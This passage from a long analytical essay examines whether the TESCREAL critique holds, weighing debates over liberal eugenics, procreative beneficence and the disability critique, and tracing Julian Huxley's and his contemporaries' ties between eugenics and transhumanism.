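Torres calls the conspiracy objection "risible", replying that TESCREAL is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced the worldview of Silicon Valley, and that the evidence for it is overwhelming. Torres adds that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything or given a talk about the concept, and so had only a few social media posts to work from. The dates only partly support this. Torres's overview of the acronym for Truthdig came out three days after Hughes and Sennesh's essay, but Gebru had spoken at Stanford about eugenics and AGI in February, and *The Washington Spectator* had published an explainer on TESCREAL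 on 1 May.

Torres is right about the word "conspiracy". A conspiracy requires people to act together in secret, and Gebru and Torres rely heavily on what people published under their own names. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the charge of conspiracy theory was made in bad faith. The commenter found the links between the movements "very obvious", apart from cosmism, and asked whether it is a conspiracy theory to put people loosely into an unflattering category. Still, the method resembles conspiracy thinking in one way, as Hughes and Sennesh noticed. People who believe in a conspiracy tend to dismiss quarrels among its members as unimportant, and the reply about small differences does the same. Torres has at least made the claim easier to test by saying who does not count as a TESCREAList.

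Looking for connections also makes it easy to see ones that aren't there. The same commenter supported the eugenics charge by saying that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a whole chapter on enhancing human intelligence through selective breeding. Other readers checked the book. The chapter surveys possible routes to superintelligence, and one of its five sections is about biological cognition. Bostrom gives selective breeding one paragraph and sets it aside because it would face major political and moral obstacles and biotechnology would overtake it anyway. The commenter admitted misremembering and said that Bostrom had been discussing genetic selection.

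Torres now describes the core of the bundle as "a libertarian version of transhumanism", which implies that there are other versions. A reader of Brennan's essay offered a good example of the progressive wing in Iain M. Banks, a socialist whose Culture novels depict a classless future run by benevolent AIs, where people freely use genetic modification. But the reader also pointed out that many leftists of the 1930s supported eugenics. The existence of a progressive wing therefore answers the accusation that these movements are reactionary, but does little to answer the accusation of eugenics.

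### Other family trees

Some critics think Gebru and Torres have identified the wrong ancestors, or too few of them. Much of Torres's evidence that the movements are dangerous consists of thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, whose practitioners also ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building. If so, the taste for repugnant conclusions came from academic philosophy and can be explained without going back to Galton. Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that there is a danger in this, but finds little evidence that they act on the monstrous ones.

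The philosopher Seth Lazar complained in 2026 that the acronym TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres challenges him to explain how the race to build superintelligence began without mentioning all seven ideologies. Lazar would find it hard to leave out at least the singularitarians. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and Torres credits the summit with helping DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. But a historian could concede this point entirely and never mention eugenics. The oldest work on Torres's list of founding documents is Max More's "The Extropian Principles", which Torres dates to 1998. Torres suggests that a deeper history would go back to capitalism and Francis Bacon's vision of science, but has not yet published one.

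Torres mentions eugenics in that piece mainly when explaining why people dislike the label. Torres concedes that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", because the two introduced it for people they regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. Torres then repeats that transhumanism is itself a radical form of eugenics. This is an argument from definition, so it doesn't depend on the history. A reader on LessWrong objected that Torres gave many sources for the history and none for the accusations, although Torres has argued for the accusations at length elsewhere.

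One odd reply gives the critics a genealogy of their own. *The Great Idolatry* traces hostility to progress back to Jesuits and high-church Anglicans who wrote against Calvinism, rejecting predestination and trusting in ritual, art and old institutions. It argues that conservatives used the same arguments against the Enlightenment after the French Revolution, Romantic artists used them against capitalism, and activists of the 1960s brought them to the left, where Gebru and Torres adopted them. It calls this inheritance R9PRESENTATIONALism, an acronym with twenty-three components. Its author also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

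Forum readers asked whether it was satire. The author, who admits to not being an expert, was serious, and maintained that critics like Gebru and Torres draw on religious assumptions even if they are unaware of it. Gebru and Torres make a very similar claim about AI engineers and eugenics. As history, the counter-genealogy is hard to believe, and one reader reasonably asked how anyone could check it. It works better as an unintended parody, because it shows how easily resemblances and enough intermediaries can connect distant ideas. The parody does little to weaken the later part of Gebru and Torres's account, where Yudkowsky took part in Extropian discussions and hired Goertzel. It does more to weaken the earlier part, from Galton to the Extropians, wherever the only evidence is that two groups hoped for similar things.

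### Where the two sides part

Torres and most of these critics agree on more than their tone suggests. They accept that the movements' leading figures knew one another and moved between groups, that many influential people in AI hope for a posthuman future, and that plenty of effective altruists do not. One forum commenter agreed that TESCREAL is "definitely a real thing" and added that it is mostly good.

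They disagree most sharply over the fifth link, whether any of this counts against the arguments about AI risk. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people will worry about AI if they believe it might drive us extinct within thirty years, and will otherwise worry more about climate change. That is right about anyone who thinks the danger is large and near, but when a risk is small or distant, the weight one gives to future generations matters a great deal. Brennan also attacks Torres's own politics, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and asking what would happen to premature babies in intensive care. This has no bearing on where transhumanism came from, though it may be a good argument against Torres's programme.

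On the third link, from transhumanism to AI safety, the two sides disagree less about the founders than about how much the founders reveal about everyone who came later. Effective altruists disagree about the fourth link, the persistence of eugenic attitudes, and some say that liberal eugenics has considerable support in their community. The critics scrutinize the first two links least. Brennan's essay doesn't address them, and Hughes and Sennesh's point about a progressive wing is relevant to the second only if progressives had no eugenics to pass on. The critics have shown that the label is often too broad, but the early history behind it could still be true.

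## Is chosen genetic enhancement eugenics?

When Torres calls transhumanism a form of eugenics, transhumanists usually answer that they would leave enhancement to individual choice. Philosophers and historians debated this answer long before anyone applied it to AI. Their debate is mostly about genetic enhancement, the use of genetic technology to produce people with greater abilities, and about the more modest practice of testing embryos and choosing among them.

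### Was coercion the point?

The historian Diane Paul (2001), in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics*, noticed that critics and enthusiasts of genetic engineering tell nearly the same history of eugenics, centred on Nazis and compulsory sterilisation. Paul thinks this history is selective and suits the enthusiasts better. If eugenics was wrong because the state interfered in reproduction, then the state should keep out, as people who want a free market in genetic engineering already believe. Many of the critics want to regulate or ban the technology, so this history weakens their case.

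It is harder to deny that chosen genetic enhancement is eugenics if the history of eugenics includes its voluntary schemes. Galton thought it far more important to increase the number of children born to the "best stock" than to reduce the number born to the worst, and he proposed dowries for gifted young women and cheap houses for promising couples. Other eugenicists wanted to give poor women contraceptives, expecting them to use these for their own reasons. In 1969 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer recommended genetic engineering and called it a "new eugenics", even though he expected individuals to take it up voluntarily, without the state.

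The theologian Oliver Dürr adds in *Transhumanism* that people who are legally free to choose may still face heavy pressure from other people's expectations. He quotes the historian Alison Bashford's view that eugenics worked through liberal forms of government at least as often as through authoritarian coercion.

Susan Levin doubts that transhumanists believe in choice as firmly as they say. In *Playing to lose*, an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, she finds two incompatible arguments in their writings. When they deny any tie to eugenics, they stress autonomy and say parents may accept or refuse enhancement according to their own values. When they recommend enhancement, they argue on utilitarian grounds that the right course is the one that produces the most well-being across generations, which makes refusing enhancement a mistake. They compare enhancing intelligence with vaccines,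 fluoridated water and seat-belt laws, all of which governments have imposed. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom Levin counts as transhumanists, argue that people are morally required to enhance their altruism and sense of justice biologically, so that nobody destroys humanity. Levin points out that this would work only if nobody could opt out. On her reading, even Bostrom, who says no one should impose a single solution from above, has favoured pressuring people through insurance and education to prepare the way for legal mandates.

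Levin also observes that transhumanists usually compare themselves with the Nazis, which makes it easy to deny the charge of eugenics. She would compare them with Anglo-American eugenicists such as Hermann Muller, Karl Pearson and J. B. S. Haldane, who openly put overall well-being first.

If Levin has read these writers correctly, they cannot rely on choice alone to separate themselves from that tradition. But a utilitarian argument for enhancement does not make enhancement eugenic, any more than a utilitarian argument for seat belts makes them eugenic. Utilitarianism is older than eugenics, so a shared moral theory is weak evidence of descent. A utilitarian can also defend reproductive freedom because governments have a terrible record of deciding who should have children. Levin's argument works better as a warning that people who defend a freedom only because it does more good than harm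 may give it up if they decide it no longer does.

### Liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended liberal eugenics in a 1998 article and a 2004 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders agree that the old eugenics was wrong but think theirs lacks the features that made it wrong. Parents would make the choice themselves and could act on different ideas of a good life. The intended benefit would go to the child or the family rather than the nation or the race. Defenders add that the science is now much better.

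Defenders of chosen genetic enhancement argue largely from what people already accept. Parents may shape their children through schooling and diet, so defenders say they should also be allowed to do so through genes if the result is similar. In *Liberalism and Eugenics*, a critical account of Agar's position, Robert Sparrow (2010) reports a further argument that our idea of normal health already reflects modern food and medicine, so it seems arbitrary to let parents bring a child up to normal but not enhance a healthy one.

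Agar would limit parents' choices. He worries that they might all choose alike, for example by avoiding children likely to be gay in a society that mistreats gay people, and so reduce the variety of lives that liberals value. He would therefore allow only changes that benefit children whatever way of life they grow up to choose. Parents should not engineer a child to be seven foot two, for example, because that height would greatly help a basketball player but hinder a would-be jockey, and they cannot know which their child will want to be. By the same rule, they could engineer a child to hear but not to be deaf. Agar even questions whether an IQ of around 160 is clearly better for a child than a more moderate one. *Liberal Eugenics*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, fairly describes him as defending reproductive freedom more than enhancement.

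Somebody still has to decide which changes would benefit a child whatever way of life they lead, and Sparrow thinks this leaves Agar with a dilemma. If parents decide, their prejudices will shape the next generation. If the state decides, it will again have the central role it had in eugenics. The problem with parents is serious, especially because sex and skin colour are neither abilities nor ways of life, so Agar's rule barely covers them. The problem with the state seems less serious. Governments already stop parents from refusing life-saving treatment for their children, and a government can forbid a few genetic choices without planning the population's heredity.

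Agar's defence depends on accepting that there are many kinds of good life. In a passage from his book quoted on BLTC's *Liberal Eugenics?*, he contrasts this pluralism with "monism", the belief that there is one best way to live. A monist would use enhancement to bring everyone closer to that ideal. Agar's examples of monism are Nazism and, less objectionably, the utilitarian view that the best life has the most pleasure and the least suffering. Other defenders of enhancement come much closer to monism.

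### A duty to have the best child

Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among embryos should pick the one with the best chance of the best life. He calls this the principle of procreative beneficence. It covers intelligence and memory as well as disease, and applies even to small differences. If two embryos are the same except that one is likely to have mild asthma, the parents should choose the other. Savulescu says the duty is moral and the law should not enforce it, though the state may encourage people to fulfil it, much as it runs campaigns against smoking.

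The parents do not owe this duty to the child. If they had chosen another embryo, this child would never have existed, so the choice cannot have made the child better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Savulescu accepts it and treats the duty as a duty to make the world better. But this weakens the claim that the new eugenics differs from the old by benefiting the child. Editing an embryo's genes might benefit the child it becomes, whereas choosing among embryos only determines which child will exist. In 2011 Jakob Elster went further and proposed that parents should have the child whose life will "maximize the expected overall value in the world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him, an aim Galton could largely have accepted.

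Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu and John Harris, who defends a similar duty, have brought back much of what they reject. Two sets of genes will almost never offer exactly equal prospects in the same surroundings, so there will nearly always be a best embryo. On their view, all parents in those surroundings should want the same sort of child. If a stranger's spare embryo has better prospects than any of their own, the parents should have that one instead.

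In a racist and sexist society, a tall, white, heterosexual boy can expect an easier life, so parents who care only about the child's prospects should choose him. Savulescu replies that we should fight injustice by changing society rather than by selecting children. Sparrow answers that this sacrifices the well-being of individuals to social goals, which is what the old eugenicists did. Sparrow's answer is hard to reconcile with his own account of embryo selection. Parents who decline to select a white child sacrifice nobody's well-being, because the child they have would not otherwise exist.

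Sparrow is more convincing about the means. If parents do wrong by ignoring the duty, other people have reason to say so, and to campaign for better babies as the eugenics societies did. Someone who judges policies only by their results also cannot rule out force. Suppose certain genes gave partial resistance to a dangerous infection. Parents who did not select for them would put their neighbours' children at risk, and the case for a law requiring selection would resemble the case for compulsory vaccination. Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane deny that their principle depends on judging everything by results, but Sparrow finds their denial unconvincing. He allows that other defenders of enhancement may escape the objection. Savulescu's principle does share with Galton the idea that possible people can be ranked and that there is a duty to prefer those at the top.

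### The disability critique

Disability scholars such as Adrienne Asch and Marsha Saxton object to how defenders of enhancement rank lives. Many defenders agree that parents should not choose children to suit a racist or sexist society. The critics ask why parents may then choose children to suit a society that treats disabled people badly. Deafness is a disadvantage partly because hearing people have arranged the world for themselves. Selection could also hurt living disabled people by reinforcing prejudice against them.

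Thousands of couples, each deciding privately, can change who is born as much as a government policy could. Studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia suggest that about 80 to 90% of parents end a pregnancy after a test finds certain disorders. But the critique applies much more strongly to deafness or Down syndrome than to Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease that usually kills in early childhood however well society treats the child.

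### Those who accept the word

In 2018 the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly published an article called "Defending Eugenics", and critics organised petitions against it and called for his dismissal. In 2021 he, Agar, Peter Singer and three others published *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, 2021), which accepts the word and argues that almost everyone supports eugenics of some kind. They call anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable a eugenicist. They say choosing an embryo to avoid serious cognitive disability is morally like avoiding heavy drinking in pregnancy. They reject the Nazi programmes, but they think eugenics, unlike slavery, includes good practices as well as bad ones. They also acknowledge a drawback that disability scholars describe. One of them has type 1 diabetes and recognises that preventing the disease could leave him with fewer people who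 share his condition and less research into treating it, though he still thinks prevention is worthwhile.

Critics of bioethics could quote the article as an admission. In *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (2021), the philosopher Melinda Hall wrote that it confirmed her argument, made in a 2016 book, that the supposed transhumanist and eugenic fringe of bioethics is really its core.

In *Eugenics offended*, the philosopher Robert Wilson (2021) argues that the confession rests on a bad definition. He defines eugenics as an attempt to improve humanity over generations by changing the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population. A woman may want a prenatal test to protect her own health or to plan for the child she is going to have, so approving of the test does not make someone a eugenicist. Eugenicists also restricted immigration and took children from their families, neither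 of which involved genetic enhancement. Wilson had granted in 2019, however, that some aspects of eugenics are "perhaps even philosophically defensible".

Wilson also reports that Agar, the philosopher who did most to promote the phrase "liberal eugenics", has since described his advocacy of liberal eugenics as "philosophical shit-stirring". Critics should therefore be careful about treating the phrase as an admission.

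### Four cases

Whether a real practice counts as eugenics can depend on which of four definitions is used. One counts only coercion as eugenics. A much broader one, which Veit and colleagues take from a book by Calum MacKellar and Christopher Bechtel, covers any attempt to improve the genetic heritage of "a child, a community, or humanity in general". The philosopher Philip Kitcher defines eugenics by its effects, and includes policies and choices that predictably change the genes of future people, regardless of intent. Wilson defines it by the aim of improving a population.

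| Definition | Carrier screening | Selecting embryos against a fatal disease | Selecting embryos for predicted IQ | State sterilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Any intended genetic improvement | Yes, if the aim is to avoid an affected child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable genetic effects | Yes, if couples act on the results | Yes | Yes, if the prediction works at all | Yes |
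| Aim of improving a population | Depends on the programme | Usually no | Depends on the aim | Yes |

Carrier screening tells healthy couples whether they could pass on an inherited disease. Critics have called it eugenics, and Dive and Newson (2021) set out to answer that charge in *Reproductive carrier screening*. Veit and colleagues think genetic counselling for groups at high risk of diseases like Tay-Sachs may be the most straightforwardly eugenic policy of all. By Wilson's definition, whether such a programme is eugenics depends on what its organisers want. A clinic that informs couples so they can decide for themselves is not practising eugenics, but a health ministry that wants fewer people with the disease in the next generation may be.

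Tay-Sachs also shows that changing who is born doesn't necessarily improve the gene pool. A child gets the disease only by inheriting a faulty gene from both parents, so two healthy carriers have a one-in-four chance of an affected child in each pregnancy. Affected children die before they can pass the gene on, so preventing their births doesn't reduce the number of copies that reach later generations. If the parents have an unaffected child instead, that child has a two-in-three chance of being a carrier. Unless parents also reject carrier embryos, selection could make the gene very slightly more common. Galton would have considered that a failure, but the parents would not, because they wanted a child who would live.

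Selecting for predicted IQ, which some companies already offer, is the hardest case. A couple who do this because they want a clever child have the same aim as parents who pay for tutors, and by Wilson's definition they are not practising eugenics. Someone who urges every couple to select this way so that the next generation will be more intelligent has a eugenic aim, even if nobody is forced to take part.

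The coercion definition would exclude nearly all transhumanists. But it would also exclude Galton's dowries and the British campaign for voluntary sterilisation, and a definition of eugenics cannot be right if it leaves out much of what its founder proposed. Under the two broadest definitions, genetic enhancement is eugenics, but so is a couple's effort to avoid having a child with Tay-Sachs. Torres can use these definitions to justify the label, but needs a further argument, such as Sparrow's or the disability scholars', to show that transhumanists are doing something wrong.

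Wilson's definition is the most useful for testing the charge, because it separates transhumanists by what they want. Under it, someone who wants to make humanity more intelligent by influencing which children are born is a eugenicist, whether or not the state uses force, while someone who thinks enhancement should be available to anyone who chooses it need not be. The definition is harder to apply to life-extending drugs and memory implants, which change people without changing what they pass on to their children, and to the digital successors that Torres calls eugenic. Wilson says that eugenicists have typically focused on reproduction and heritable traits, but leaves the exact boundary open.

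## Did eugenicists create transhumanism?

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a eugenicist by Wilson's definition and by most others. He also made "transhumanism" the name of a creed. Whether eugenicists created transhumanism depends largely on how his eugenics and his transhumanism were connected.

Julian Huxley was a zoologist, the first director-general of UNESCO, and the elder brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley. Readers of *The Spectator* ranked him above Bertrand Russell and Ernest Rutherford among Britain's five best brains. He became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and as president from 1959 to 1962 (Dunér, *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, 2025).

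### A eugenicist against race science

Huxley actively promoted eugenics. In the 1920s he thought society should control "the individual's right to bring children into the world", and he favoured segregating and sterilising people then called feeble-minded. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter that he and four others sent to British geneticists in February 1927, when the Eugenics Society wanted scientific support for a sterilisation bill. Four geneticists had joined by the following month. Two years later Huxley and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but legal obstacles stopped them. In 1931 he and H. G. Wells wrote that the people they considered unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept the operation.

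Huxley's record on race is more mixed. He published racist views about Black Americans in 1924. But in *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon argued that the word "race" has no scientific meaning when applied to humans. They proposed "ethnic group" instead, and said that the mixing of peoples had benefited humanity. The book became an important part of the scientific case against Nazi race theory. In 1936, Huxley still suggested that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament.

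A person can deny that there are pure races and still believe that some individuals are born better than others, as Huxley did. He wanted social equality partly for the sake of eugenics. In his 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society, he said that poor people were shorter because of their surroundings, not their genes, so nobody could judge their heredity by looking at them. He argued that if everyone had the same food, exercise and schooling, the remaining differences would be mainly genetic, and eugenicists could see what they were selecting. His education had prepared him to think this way. *Helping to Bridge the Gap Between Genetics and Development* (Bernhardt-Radu, 2025) shows that his Oxford teachers taught him that an animal's traits come from heredity and development acting together.

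The historian Marianne Sommer has argued that new findings in genetics led Huxley to see human diversity as cutting across race, class and gender, and that he therefore mostly deferred the idea of steering evolution through eugenics to the future. Dunér thinks this understates his commitment to eugenics, and the evidence supports her. Huxley was campaigning for a sterilisation law in the same years, although he insisted that sterilisation should be voluntary and said the Nazis had a "crazy mentality" about eugenics.

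### The essay and what lay behind it

Huxley never mentions genes, breeding or eugenics in "Transhumanism", the essay that opens his 1957 collection, *New Bottles for New Wine*. He writes that the universe is becoming conscious of itself in human beings, and that humanity has in effect become managing director of evolution without asking for the job. That job is to realize human possibilities as fully as people can. Huxley wants schools to bring out children's talents, calls ugly towns immoral, and asks why people should not learn the technique of mystical ecstasy as they learn tennis. He says that how people develop after birth depends on their circumstances and their own efforts, and that even the most fortunate live far below their capacity. Most of the improvement he describes could therefore happen to people already born.

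The essay touches on heredity, if at all, in one clause near the end, where Huxley says that we must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity" and therefore need a policy to slow population growth. The clause and the policy take up fewer than forty of the essay's roughly 1,600 words. Huxley certainly knew that "quality" was a eugenicist's word, but a reader who knew only this essay would take transhumanism for a mixture of adult education and secular religion. The Spectator (1958) reviewed the collection largely as a book about science and religion.

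Huxley's other writings connect transhumanism to eugenics much more closely. In 1936 he said that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future". On 11 February 1951 he wrote in a private note, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He first used the word publicly that April, in a two-part lecture in Washington. In the published version, he wrote that eugenics might eventually provide "an overriding, long-term human motive". So eugenics was part of Huxley's public introduction of transhumanism, even though he left it out of the famous essay.

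Huxley's biology explains why he thought eugenics and transhumanism belonged together. He defined progress in evolution as growing control over the environment and independence from it. He believed natural selection had reached its limits in almost every line of descent, and that only humans could still make major progress. In 1942 he wrote that progress "hangs on but a single thread", the human germ-plasm, which is the hereditary material parents pass on. Since natural selection was slow and had no purpose, he thought people would have to take over the selecting.

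In his Galton Lecture of June 1962, Julian Huxley told the Eugenics Society how humanity might improve itself genetically. He spoke of "the massive imperfection of man as a species", and argued that artificial selection would have to be planned and fast because culture was changing thousands of times faster than biology. He wanted to discourage people he considered genetically defective from having children. In this period he also advocated artificial insemination with the frozen sperm of "outstanding" men. He hoped to raise the level of many talents instead of breeding one ideal type, and by then he expected to do it by persuasion and consent.

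Other biologists criticized Huxley's ideas. Peter Medawar denied in 1959 that anyone knew how to direct human evolution towards a chosen goal. Alfred Mirsky, reviewing Huxley's essays in 1964, accused him of lacking humane feeling and suggested he was more a political actor than a scientist. Huxley replied that he had long criticized racist theories and that genetic and social improvement could not be separated.

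Huxley went on defending eugenics by name after the essay appeared, and two years later he became president of the Eugenics Society, so "transhumanism" was probably not just a polite new name for eugenics after the Nazis had disgraced the old one. According to his private note, he meant "trans-" to replace "evolutionary" in "evolutionary humanism", his earlier name for the same outlook. He had wanted a new religion based on evolution since the 1910s, when he was also beginning to argue for eugenics, and neither interest clearly produced the other.

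Huxley's essay defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which sounds spiritual. The scholar Nasser Zakariya takes "trans-" to mean mainly that people would cross the boundaries between nations, cultures and fields of knowledge. Dunér argues that Huxley also meant physical change, possibly even a new species. Her interpretation fits his work as a whole better, but it doesn't rule out the spiritual meaning suggested by the essay. Huxley thought people could transcend themselves through education and inner life now, and through better heredity later.

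### What historians make of Huxley

In *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, Riskin (2026) writes that Huxley "personifies" the joining of genetics, eugenics and the modern synthesis, the mid-century theory combining Darwin's natural selection with genetics. Alison Bashford finds clear continuity between Huxley's transhumanism and today's. The only real difference she sees is that Huxley thought mostly about the species, while later transhumanists think about a person's right to choose. Paul Weindling treats Huxley as a bridge from the old eugenics to a newer kind based on molecular biology, and suggests that he kept eugenics looking humane by linking it to human rights.

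Dunér agrees with Bashford about the individual but finds Weindling's judgement too moralistic. She accepts that transhumanism is tied to eugenic thought, but also traces it to Darwinism, experimental biology, and the despair that two world wars caused. Rather than "eugenics", she prefers "eugenic impulse", the historian Nathaniel Comfort's term for the wish to relieve suffering and perfect human beings. The term describes Huxley well, but it is too broad to establish descent. By her own account, many people who use modern medicine share the impulse, and few of them got it from the Eugenics Society.

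An *Aeon* essay excerpted by Bunk warns against immediately equating Huxley's ideas with the horrors of Nazi Germany, because European eugenicists often preferred counselling and family grants to force. This is fair but incomplete, since Huxley also spent years trying to legalise sterilisation.

### Where the word came from

Huxley did not invent the word "transhumanism". Dante made up the verb *trasumanar* in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human on the way to God, and an English translator rendered it with "transhuman" in 1814. A French philosophical journal printed *transhumanisme* in 1900 without defining it. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, find the first developed use in a lecture that the French engineer Jean Coutrot gave on 28 May 1939, though Dunér dates Coutrot's use of the word to 1937. Coutrot, who was enthusiastic about organising society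 rationally, was vague about what he meant by it. He sometimes described transhumanism as an ideology that would bring different psychological types together, and sometimes as a humanism that would change as people changed.

In 1940 the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall wrote of St Paul's transhumanism, by which he meant the power to go beyond the human condition to meet God. The scholars Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak think that Huxley may have picked up the word from Lighthall. Dunér finds no evidence for this, as Lighthall and Huxley never met and left no correspondence. Coutrot is a more plausible source because he and Aldous Huxley were friends, but Dard and Moatti doubt that the matter can be settled. In his own note, Huxley credits T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, in which a character describes how suffering makes a human being "transhumanised". Huxley's friend Pierre Teilhard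 de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, also wrote in 1949 of giving everyone the chance to "trans-humanise" themselves.

In Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation*, the word "transhumanism" appears only in the revised edition of 1957, but many histories say he coined it in the original edition of 1927. This mistake dates the word to the year of his recruiting letter to the geneticists, which makes its connection with eugenics look closer than it was.

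Dante, Lighthall, Eliot and Teilhard all used words like "transhumanism" in a religious sense. Coutrot's sense was secular. The eugenicist surgeon Alexis Carrel, who in 1935 had recommended killing some criminals with gas, belonged to the circle around Coutrot's study centre, but Coutrot's various definitions have nothing to do with breeding. The word already had a long religious history when Huxley used it, and he added evolution to its meaning.

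### Haldane, Bernal and Muller

The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls Huxley, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal the "prophets of transhumanism". The geneticist H. J. Muller belongs with them because Huxley borrowed from him. All four were on the political left, at least for a time, but they differed widely over eugenics.

Haldane gave *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* as a talk in Cambridge in 1923. In its best-known part, a student of the future looks back on the invention of ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb. The transhumanist part of the book is this use of technology to free people from a basic condition of biological life. But in Haldane's story only a few superior men and women become the ancestors of each new generation. The student believes that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because of the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of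 the population". Galton had the same fear, and Haldane imagined a more futuristic remedy for it.

Haldane helped found the Oxford University Eugenics Society in 1913, as Aylward and colleagues recount, but he later made fun of the eugenic official, whom he imagined as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer. In a 1924 essay, he praised British eugenicists for persuading intelligent people to have more children, then attacked many of them for opposing measures that would help the children of the poor. He said that much of what Americans did in the name of eugenics had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. He objected to class prejudice and bad science but did not reject the idea of improving human heredity.

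Bernal, a crystallographer and a Communist, came closest to modern transhumanism. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he imagined people living in large artificial globes in space. After a century or so of ordinary life, a person would have their brain moved into a machine with artificial senses and might later join other brains in a compound mind. Lit Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* mentions his plan to get rid of the "useless parts of the body" and places him in the same scientific generation as Haldane and Huxley.

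Bernal thought eugenics was inadequate. Eugenicists might eventually give us beautiful, healthy and long-lived people, he wrote, but "they do not touch the alteration of the species". He thought changing the germ-plasm, which he called Haldane's favourite method, would be slow and would never get beyond the limits of flesh and blood. Torres says some eugenicists asked why they should stop at the best possible human beings. Bernal's book gives that account some support, because he treated eugenics as a first step that would not go far enough. But his solution was surgery and engineering, which did not depend on who had children. He did show contempt for ordinary people, though, and thought scientists might leave the rest of humanity on Earth in a kind of well-run zoo.

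Muller's *Out of the Night* (1935) is the most eugenic of the three books. Muller, an American, finished it in Moscow and presented it to Stalin, but soon afterwards decided it was safer to leave for Spain. He wanted women to have the choice of artificial insemination with the sperm of exceptional men, and thought that many would be proud to have a child of Lenin or Darwin. He hoped that within a century or two most people could have the inborn gifts of a genius. Transhumanists share his ambition to direct evolution, but his immediate goal was to make the best existing human qualities common. He was much less interested than Bernal in leaving the human body behind.

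Muller also harshly criticized the eugenics movement, which he called "hopelessly perverted" by race and class prejudice. Like Huxley, he argued that inequality hid people's real hereditary differences and that eugenics would have to wait for social reform. In the 1960s he defended Huxley and stressed that a modern eugenics could allow free choice. He disagreed with mainstream eugenicists about whom they admired and how they proposed to proceed, but he remained convinced that humanity should improve its heredity by selection.

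### Ancestors outside eugenics

Transhumanists often claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their true heritage, as the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes. A reviewer for La Vie des idées objects that this leaves out important sources, including eugenics, cybernetics and religious millenarianism. The objection is fair, but transhumanism also draws on humanism and the Enlightenment.

The Marquis de Condorcet, hiding from the Jacobins in 1793 and 1794, predicted that human lifespans would keep increasing, with no limit that anyone could specify. Paul Jorion's blog traces Condorcet's belief in human perfectibility to Rousseau, and says Condorcet credited it to his mentor Turgot for political reasons. Dunér doubts that such thinkers were transhumanists in any useful sense, because they wanted to rearrange society and could not yet see humanity as an unfinished biological species. This is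 mostly right, but Condorcet did ask whether education might improve the physical constitution that parents pass on to their children, and he pointed to the breeds of domestic animals. That makes him a better ancestor of transhumanism than Dunér allows, and a little closer to Galton.

William Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* appeared in 1872, three years after Galton's *Hereditary Genius* and before the word "eugenics" was coined. First Things' *Early Transhumanism* quotes a passage in which Reade wrote that our bodies "belong to the lower animals" and that science would one day transform them by means nobody could yet imagine. Reade was hoping for much the same thing as Bernal.

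Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, is the clearest contrast with eugenics. He taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, and to settle other worlds so that they would have somewhere to live. Whereas Galton wanted to influence who would be born, Fyodorov thought people should devote themselves to resurrecting their parents instead of having more children.

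The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) that we freeze the dead until doctors can revive and cure them, a practice now known as cryonics. He got the idea partly from a science-fiction story he read as a boy. By 1972 he was also writing about what he called human engineering, but as Dunér points out, he expected it to change people who were already alive, and he cared more about the individual than the group. A person can want to be frozen purely for their own benefit, without holding any view about the birth rate.

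These examples show that people could arrive at the central hopes of transhumanism without eugenics, and that some did so before the Eugenics Society existed. They do not show that Huxley learned from Fyodorov, or that anyone in the 1990s learned from Reade, because resemblance is weak evidence of influence. It is equally weak evidence that transhumanists got their ideas from the eugenicists.

### How far the first link holds

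The charge's first link, from eugenics to transhumanism, is documented for Huxley but overstated as a claim about transhumanism as a whole. Huxley, a leading eugenicist, made "transhumanism" the name of a creed and believed that selective reproduction would help to fulfil it. His theory of evolution gave him the same reason to support eugenics and transhumanism, so it would be misleading to call the overlap a coincidence. Haldane and Muller, who were also eugenicists, were among the first to imagine people using new technology to direct human evolution.

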